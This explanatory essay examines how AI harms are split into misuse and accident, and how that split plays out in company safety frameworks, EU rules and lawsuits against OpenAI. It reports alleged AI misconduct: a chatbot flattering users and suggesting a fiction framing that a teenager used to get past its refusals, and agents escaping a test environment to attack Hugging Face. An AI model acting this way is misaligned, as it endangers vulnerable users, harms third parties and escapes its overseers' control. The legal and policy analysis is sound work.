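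Some harms could be large enough and still not qualify. The imaginary chatbot from the discussion of reporting has 100 million regular users, about 9,000 of whom would die by suicide each year without it. If the chatbot raised that number by a tenth, it would cause 900 deaths a year, or 2,700 over three years. But the deaths would happen one at a time, and the company could reduce them by changing the product, so the risk would probably fail the last criterion. The deaths would not be a "single incident" either.

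OpenAI says safety measures outside its frameworks deal with many less severe risks, so a chatbot may well have safeguards for users who talk about suicide. But the frameworks set no threshold for these harms at which the company must hold the model back.

OpenAI has no category for competition either, but one clause covers it. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that the company publicly admits what it is doing, and that it stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI could be strongly tempted to do so, since it estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The managers in the invented case loosened their filter because their rivals had, and a clause like this one would at least have required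 them to say so publicly.

### Misuse that the provider has to plan for

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks that arise in normal use and "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the system's interaction with other systems.

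Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants, and its instructions tell recruiters to read every application. A recruiter with 800 applications and one afternoon will probably reject everyone below a certain score. Article 9 requires the provider to consider this likely behavior, even though it goes against the instructions, and to look first for a design that reduces the risk, such as hiding the scores until someone has opened the application. The provider must add suitable controls for any risk it can't remove that way, and give recruiters information and, where appropriate, training.

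The idea comes from product safety. EU rules for machinery have long required manufacturers to consider how people will predictably misuse a machine, and carmakers likewise have to allow for some ordinary abuse of their vehicles, even if the law or the contract forbids it. "Misuse" is broader in these rules than in most writing on AI because it doesn't require a harmful purpose. It covers the recruiter, who is only in a hurry, so much of what the Act calls misuse is what other people would call an accident.

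The definition doesn't exclude crimes, though a provider could argue that nobody would have foreseen an elaborate one. The case of the man who asked a chatbot for a foul gas would be easy, since the company's own safety staff had predicted that dangerous answers would get through. But Article 9 wouldn't apply to that case, because a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. Its requirements for hiring systems are among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed.

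### A ban on the product

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban adds to the AI Act's older prohibitions, most of which cover "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of a system, and so apply to both the company that supplies the system and the person who uses it. A company that breaks one of the older prohibitions risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

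An app sold for undressing people in photographs is a simple case. Its developer intends that use, so it would be wrong to call the result "misuse"; Hoffmann would call it harm by design.

A general image generator such as Grok is a harder case, because it can make thousands of harmless pictures and makes forbidden ones only when a user asks and nothing stops it. If a ban depends on a system's purpose, the provider can reply that it never wanted such images and that its terms of use prohibit them. If leaving out reasonable safeguards is enough to break the ban, that defence fails, and deploying the system without them becomes an offence alongside the user's request. The second version is the one that would matter if the Grok episode were repeated, but it would also force regulators to decide how good a filter has to be, because no filter stops every request.

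### Where safeguards against misuse belong

Most of these rules assume that the developer can make a model safe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed this in 2024. They argued that safety is not a property of a model, at least for misuse, because whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a convincing email to get people to open a dangerous link. The text may be no different from honest marketing. The harm comes from the link, which the criminal can add afterwards. A model that refused to write any persuasive email would be useless to many honest people, and the criminal could write one without it. The email provider can see the link, the sender and how many other people got the same message. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that most defences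 against misuse belong downstream, in places like email filters. They make an exception for child sexual abuse material, where the output is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

One objection is that regulators already check the design of dangerous products such as aircraft and medicines, even though the way people use them can also do harm. Another is that a small company building a booking assistant can't afford to train its own model, and a filter added on top may not catch what the underlying model can do. If the developer fixes a problem once, every company that uses the model benefits. The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also tended to hold developers highly responsible for malicious use.

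Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't carry over to misalignment either. A disposition to deceive the people who run a model is a property of the model itself, and an email filter won't help. Their claim is therefore strongest for misuse, the risk that much of DeepMind's work on refusals and access addresses.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if one asks who can recognise the harm. Anyone who looks at an image of child abuse can see what is wrong with it, so the developer can and should block it. A phishing email looks innocent to the developer, and the email provider has a better chance of spotting it. The request for a foul gas falls between these two cases. A question about mixing two cleaning products could come from anyone, but the man said he wanted to drive his neighbour out of her garden. A company that runs its own chatbot sees remarks like that, while a developer that has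 published its model's weights doesn't.

Other critics object to rules that cover only the model, whatever the danger. They think regulators should start with a harm and trace everything that contributes to it, rather than start with a model's potentially dangerous ability and imagine the harms that could follow. They compare model-only rules to the response to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. The authorities afterwards spent $14.5 billion on flood defences around New Orleans, but weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had contributed to the deaths along with the broken levees.

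The critics add that rules about models leave most of the decisions to the companies that build them, which have many engineers but little knowledge of subjects such as sexual abuse. Charities that work with victims of image abuse know more about it and already keep databases that help websites recognise known pictures. The people who assemble training data can use these databases to remove such pictures before training. Payment companies can refuse to serve undressing apps, search engines can stop listing the results, and websites can take pictures down when a victim complains.

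These measures are all useful, but spreading the work among many organisations makes it easier for each to wait for the others. The Grok case also shows how much one owner may control, since Musk's companies ran the model, the chatbot and the site where the pictures appeared. A payment company or a charity could have done little to stop the pictures at the source, while X stopped many by changing its settings.

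### The split or the size of the harm?

The gaps in these rules seem to come from how severe a harm must be before the rules apply, rather than from the split between misuse and accident. The fake nudes are a clear case of misuse, but OpenAI's thresholds exclude them because the harm is too small. If the companies had kept their categories and lowered the threshold to a single serious injury, the rules would have covered both the man's request for a foul gas and many more ordinary crimes.

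A high bar makes sense because a company that had to hold back a model for every possible injury would never release one, and because tests for rare catastrophes take skill and money that a long list of smaller harms could use up. Both are reasons to cover smaller harms with separate rules, but outside Europe few such rules apply to a model before its release.

The suicides are different, because lowering the threshold would not be enough. OpenAI's safeguards mainly address a malicious user and a misaligned model. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night is not malicious, and a chatbot that keeps him talking may be doing what its developer trained it to do. Even under a rule that counted every death, someone would have to ask whether the ordinary product was dangerous in ordinary use. Here the split between misuse and accident leaves that question out, or at least makes it easy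 to forget.

Article 9 comes closer to addressing that question, since it covers both normal use and predictable misuse, regardless of anyone's motives. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, which companion apps usually are not.

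## Who pays: misuse and autonomy as defences in court

Families have begun to sue over harm they say chatbots caused in ordinary use. A company can answer that the user misused the product or that a criminal caused the harm, and courts have long had rules for both defences. If an AI agent did the damage, the company might argue that the agent acted on its own, a defence that California passed a law against in 2025.

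### How the defences work

A person who sues a company for negligence has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused their injury. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for judging care. It treats leaving out a precaution as negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the harm.

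Suppose that in the invented case of the loosened filter, the company would lose $2 million a year by restoring the strict version, and the loose one leads to five serious injuries a year at $600,000 each. The expected harm is $3 million a year, which is more than the company would lose, so it should have kept the strict filter. With only one injury a year, the company might win. Juries rarely do this calculation and companies rarely know the figures beforehand, but the safety staff's warning would show that the managers had some idea of the danger.

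A design-defect claim is about the product more than the company's conduct. In many American states, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, which lawyers call strict liability. California's Supreme Court set out two tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It is also defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to show that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

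A maker can escape liability by showing that somebody misused its product, but only if the misuse was surprising. A furniture maker should expect people to stand on its chairs to change light bulbs, so it can't use this defence just because a customer was standing on a chair when the seat broke. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Less extraordinary misuse by the injured person can still reduce what the maker pays.

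A superseding cause is a later act, often a crime, that a court treats as ending an earlier wrongdoer's liability for the harm. If a mechanic repairs a car badly and a passing gunman shoots the driver while he waits for a tow truck, the mechanic isn't liable for the shooting. But the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, makes an exception if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who gives a stranger the key to a tenant's flat therefore can't use the stranger's robbery of the tenant as a defence.

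Both defences therefore usually fail if the company should have foreseen the general kind of harm that occurred, even if not the particular person or the exact events. Lawyers can argue at length about how broadly to define that kind of harm.

Snapchat once had a filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo. A Georgia driver was allegedly using it at more than 100 miles per hour when she hit another car. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), Georgia's Supreme Court held that a maker's duty to design against foreseeable risks has no blanket exception for intentional misuse by a third party. Calling the driver's conduct misuse was therefore not enough to rule out a duty on Snapchat's part. The court did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash, and its ruling binds only Georgia's courts.

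Even if both defences fail, the wrongdoer's share of the fault can affect what the victim receives. Suppose a California jury finds the filter company negligent. It awards the neighbour $200,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $300,000 for pain and suffering, and puts 70 per cent of the fault on the man and 30 per cent on the company. If the man has no money, she can collect the whole $200,000 from the company but only 30 per cent of the $300,000, or $90,000, for a total of $290,000 out of $500,000.

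### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence.

The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. They also allege that OpenAI used technology to block people who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Proving this would help them show that a safer design was available. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm in the year before he died.

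OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). This causation argument could succeed even if nobody had misused ChatGPT.

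The company then argued in the alternative that, to the extent that anything could be called a cause, the harm came at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the passage from an NBC News report. OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or trying to bypass its safeguards.

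Defendants often list every version of an argument so that they don't lose one by leaving it out. Of the five phrases, "unforeseeable use" matters most for a complete misuse defence, because a use can be unauthorised and still be easy to foresee.

The terms of use could even hurt OpenAI on this point, because a company that forbids people to use its chatbot for self-harm has evidently thought of the possibility. ChatGPT also told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, so OpenAI must have trained it for such conversations. OpenAI could reply that it foresaw the problem in general and took reasonable care, but could not foresee that a user would carry on after so many warnings. That might be a good defence to negligence, but it works less well against a claim of defective design, which can succeed however careful the company was.

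The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He was arguing that there was no misuse, because the chatbot was built to keep talking and to agree with people, and it did so with a boy who needed someone to stop him. Kashmir Hill's reporting on the chat logs in the New York Times complicates the accusation that Adam evaded the safeguards. She wrote that he got past some refusals by saying he was writing a story, an idea ChatGPT itself had given him. If a jury accepts that account, it would be hard to call the evasion unforeseeable.

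The family also has to deal with the fact that courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. They made exceptions for defendants who had a duty to prevent it, such as a prison or a hospital, and for some who had caused the mental state that led to it. An online service with millions of users doesn't obviously resemble a hospital. The allegation that OpenAI deliberately relaxed its rules may help the family, since courts have been readier to hold a defendant responsible for a suicide when its misconduct was intentional.

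No jury has considered any of this. In February 2026 a judge coordinated the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them all. OpenAI supported this, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over the killing of Suzanne Adams by her son. The ruling, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over, and in the meantime barred further proceedings on whether the complaints were legally sound.

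The families who asked for their cases to be coordinated expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each. In their petition, which is in the same San Francisco Superior Court file, they criticise several design features: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike shows of empathy, a tendency to flatter and agree with the user, and constant availability. None of these features depends on the user intending harm.

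By July there were about two dozen suits. Swift's (2026) *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* reported that lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. Late in 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's misuse defence.

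### The Florida State University shooting

In the Raines' case, the person accused of misuse is also the person who died. The suits over a shooting at Florida State University involve a more familiar situation, where one person is accused of using a chatbot to harm others. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales on campus and wounded several others. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, with murder. He hasn't been convicted, and his trial is due in June 2027.

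Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, filed the first suit in May 2026, against OpenAI and Ikner. According to EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026), she alleges that ChatGPT gave Ikner tactical advice and that his conversations would have led "any thinking human" to conclude he was planning an imminent attack. In her account, the chatbot either failed to recognise the threat or was never properly designed to do so.

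Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting with serious injuries, sued OpenAI in August. WFSU's *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026) reports her allegation that ChatGPT did not pass the suspect's conversations to a human reviewer or restrict his account. Officials say he asked ChatGPT about earlier mass shootings and, moments before the attack, about how to load and operate his guns.

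In one response, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). On 21 October it asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that a chatbot's maker isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product, much less a defective one (Field, 2026).

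The claim that OpenAI could not have known the plan depends on what counts as knowing. Probably no employee read the messages before the attack, but OpenAI's computers processed all of them. In negligence, it is enough that a company should have known, so the question is whether a reasonable company would have had someone look at them.

The burden of monitoring depends largely on false alarms, because novelists, historians and frightened parents also ask about shootings. In August 2025 ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users. If a monitor wrongly flagged one user in 100,000 each week, staff would have about 7,000 false alarms to review. At 15 minutes each, this would take 1,750 hours, or about 44 people working full time, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily afford. If the monitor wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, the reviews would take about 4,400 people. The burden in Hand's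 formula also has to include the loss of privacy when reviewers read thousands of innocent people's conversations.

A duty to warn is a separate question, since people generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from somebody else's crime. California's Supreme Court made an exception for therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), holding that a therapist who should realise that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT has no professional licence and its users haven't entered treatment. It is closer for people who use a chatbot as a confidant, as the families say some of the users in the California cases did.

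The argument that ChatGPT isn't a product is a defence against strict liability, because the rules on defective design generally apply only to products. Even if the argument succeeds, OpenAI could still face a negligence claim. The argument is slightly at odds with OpenAI's answer in the Raines' case, which uses the language of product misuse, but a defendant is allowed to argue both that it did not sell a product and that, if it did, the customer misused it.

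A federal judge in Florida ruled on this point in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties later settled, and the ruling doesn't bind the judge in the shooting cases.

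That distinction explains much of how both sides now write their arguments. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), AI companies often describe a chatbot's answers as speech, while plaintiffs write about guardrails and default settings to make the case look like one about a defective product. The shooting cases fit this pattern. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Chabba's widow argues the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct.

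The two are difficult to separate in practice. A fact about how a gun works is the same in a conversation as in a printed manual, and courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for such facts. The plaintiffs' best argument is that a service that follows a conversation, unlike a manual, can detect that a user has spent weeks asking about massacres and can respond.

Calling the shooting a third party's crime has unusually high stakes in Florida. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a man shot in a shop's car park, the state's Supreme Court held that careless defendants could not reduce their share of the damages by blaming a gunman who had acted intentionally. A 2023 law changed this for property owners, but not for defendants in general. If the rule applies here, OpenAI escapes liability completely if the shooting was a superseding cause, but otherwise may be unable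 to shift part of the damages to the gunman.

The plaintiffs amended their suits, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet on the crime defence or on whether ChatGPT is a product.

### When nobody told the AI to do it

If an AI system causes harm that nobody requested, the company has no wrongdoer to blame and may be tempted to blame the system. Air Canada came close to doing this after its website's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the idea and ordered Air Canada to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian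 dollars.

A California statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out such an argument. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Because the law covers users as well as developers, it would also stop Henry Brown, the imaginary user who asked an AI to make money quickly, from arguing in his defence that the AI had chosen to hack the bank.

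The law still lets a defendant raise other defences, using evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or organisation. A developer could therefore lose the argument that "the agent decided to do it" and then make the similar argument that "no reasonable developer could have predicted that the agent would do it." The second argument is better law because a court can test it against the company's own warnings and test results.

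If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI in California over the agents' break-in, OpenAI could not have defended itself by saying that no human directed the attack. It could have argued that a joint attack by 700 agents was unforeseeable, and perhaps that Hugging Face had protected its systems poorly. Hugging Face's lawyers would have responded by pointing to the alert that OpenAI's staff received on 27 June.

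AB 316 also doesn't specify who should bear the machine's share of the blame. Some mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues shifted it to the user or the victim, and the California law doesn't require it to go to the developer. The law may still help victims a little by keeping a company's lawyers from inviting a jury to blame the machine.

### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. Their complaints are separate but share lawyers and long passages of text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued in June, and Texas sued later in October under its deceptive trade practices law (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, The Post Newspaper, 2026).

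The main allegation in the eight suits is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. Blaming misuse is a harder defence to make against this allegation. A state that sues over a misleading claim generally focuses on what the company told the public, and often doesn't have to prove that the claim caused a particular injury. A customer's later use of the chatbot to plan a crime doesn't change whether the company's earlier statement about safety was true.

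According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints also cover design choices. The states allege that OpenAI made its models flatter users and imitate human emotion to keep people engaged, rushed out new models with too little testing, and left some safeguards easy to get around. They present the weakness of those safeguards as evidence that the company's claims were false, not as the user's fault.

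The prosecutors frame some of their claims in terms of recklessness. According to the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026), they described a "reckless pursuit of profit". The Florida Attorney General's June complaint alleges "reckless and willful" conduct by Sam Altman and seeks to hold him personally liable, so that the company would not answer alone for his decisions.

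The suits also cover the agents that broke out of their tests, and Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states had written to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, complaining that the company "failed to confirm" that its test environment was in fact isolated. They named a precaution that people at OpenAI could have taken beforehand and did not argue over whether the break-in was an accident.

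Consumer law fits this count less clearly. Most ChatGPT subscribers were not involved in the test, and the company whose computers the agents attacked was not a consumer deceived by OpenAI. The states may have to show that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, or rely on a broader claim such as public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the eight states do claim a public nuisance.

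Some of the remedies would apply before anyone is hurt. Arkansas and some of the other states want the court to halt the testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. In September Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026). Such orders would look more like regulation than compensation, and judges may be reluctant to grant them.

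OpenAI's spokesperson told The Verge that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The states have not yet proved their allegations. Even if they do, civil penalties usually go to the state, so a bereaved family may still have to file its own lawsuit.

### Europe's new product rules

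The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. This would make it much harder to argue in the EU that ChatGPT isn't a product. The preamble excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, so a company could still argue that its chatbot had only supplied information.

A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning, and the needs of the group it is meant for. Under the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the behaviour of children or of people who lose concentration. A teenager's late-night conversations with a chatbot about his despair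 would probably fit that description.

Under the Directive, a company whose defective product caused damage can't pay the victim less because a third party's act also contributed. It can only try to recover the money from the third party afterwards. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault.

| Who or what else contributed | Negligence claim in California | EU Directive, if the product is defective |
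|---|---|---|
| A criminal who hurts someone else | Can end the company's liability if unforeseeable; otherwise can reduce its share of damages such as pain and suffering | Doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim |
| The injured person, by careless use | Reduces the compensation | Can reduce the compensation or end the claim |
| The AI system, acting on its own | No defence in itself, but the company can argue that the act was unforeseeable | No defence in itself, and the court considers the system's ability to learn |

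If a European court found the chatbot defective and also valued the neighbour's injuries at $500,000, the company would owe her the full amount, compared with $290,000 in the Californian example. She would still have to show that the defect caused her injury, and the Directive leaves much of the law of causation to each country. A national court could decide that a bizarre crime was the only real cause.

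Proof may be easier under the Directive than in the United States in some respects. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. But only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. A company can also argue in its defence that the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict that defence.

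### Foreseeability and control

Judges have to decide whether the company should have expected the harm and whether it could have prevented it. Both questions apply to misuse and to accidents. The man who wanted to frighten his neighbour would be a case of misuse and an agent that escaped its test would be an accident, but in both cases a court would want to see the warnings the company had received. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), American courts have recently looked at particular features, such as warnings, defaults and safeguards against foreseeable misuse, without first deciding whether all software is a product.

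The courts have barely begun to apply this to chatbots. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, to proceed alongside the state case over her death. OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because the two cases overlapped, according to Legal Newsline. The judge observed that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's. The ruling was procedural and did not decide fault, but it shows how poorly a single label such as "misuse" or "accident" would fit, since the same conversations allegedly led to both a crime against another person and the user's own death.

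Whether a harm counts as misuse can also depend on a crime that nobody has proved. James Gates is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence. If OpenAI argues that she misused the chatbot, the civil court will first have to decide whether she did what her husband alleges.

A developer's control over who uses its model may turn out to matter as much as foreseeability. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports another April case, in which a judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended for about three weeks after his former girlfriend said he was using ChatGPT to harass her. The order made no finding that OpenAI was liable. But a court can make such an order only because OpenAI runs the service and can lock a user out, which a developer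 could not do to someone running its model from published weights.

Intent still matters in these cases, and in that sense the defenders of the split are right to consider malice. Intent makes the wrongdoer a defendant, often leads to a conviction, and can change how much the company has to pay. A company can also argue more convincingly that it could not have foreseen the harm when a determined criminal spends weeks disguising his purpose than when he states it in his first message.

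What counts as foreseeable changes as incidents are reported, and this weakness should worry companies more than victims. In July 2026, OpenAI could plausibly call the attack on Hugging Face a surprise. A developer whose agents attack another company next year will find that much harder, as will the next company whose chatbot spends months discussing suicide with a child.
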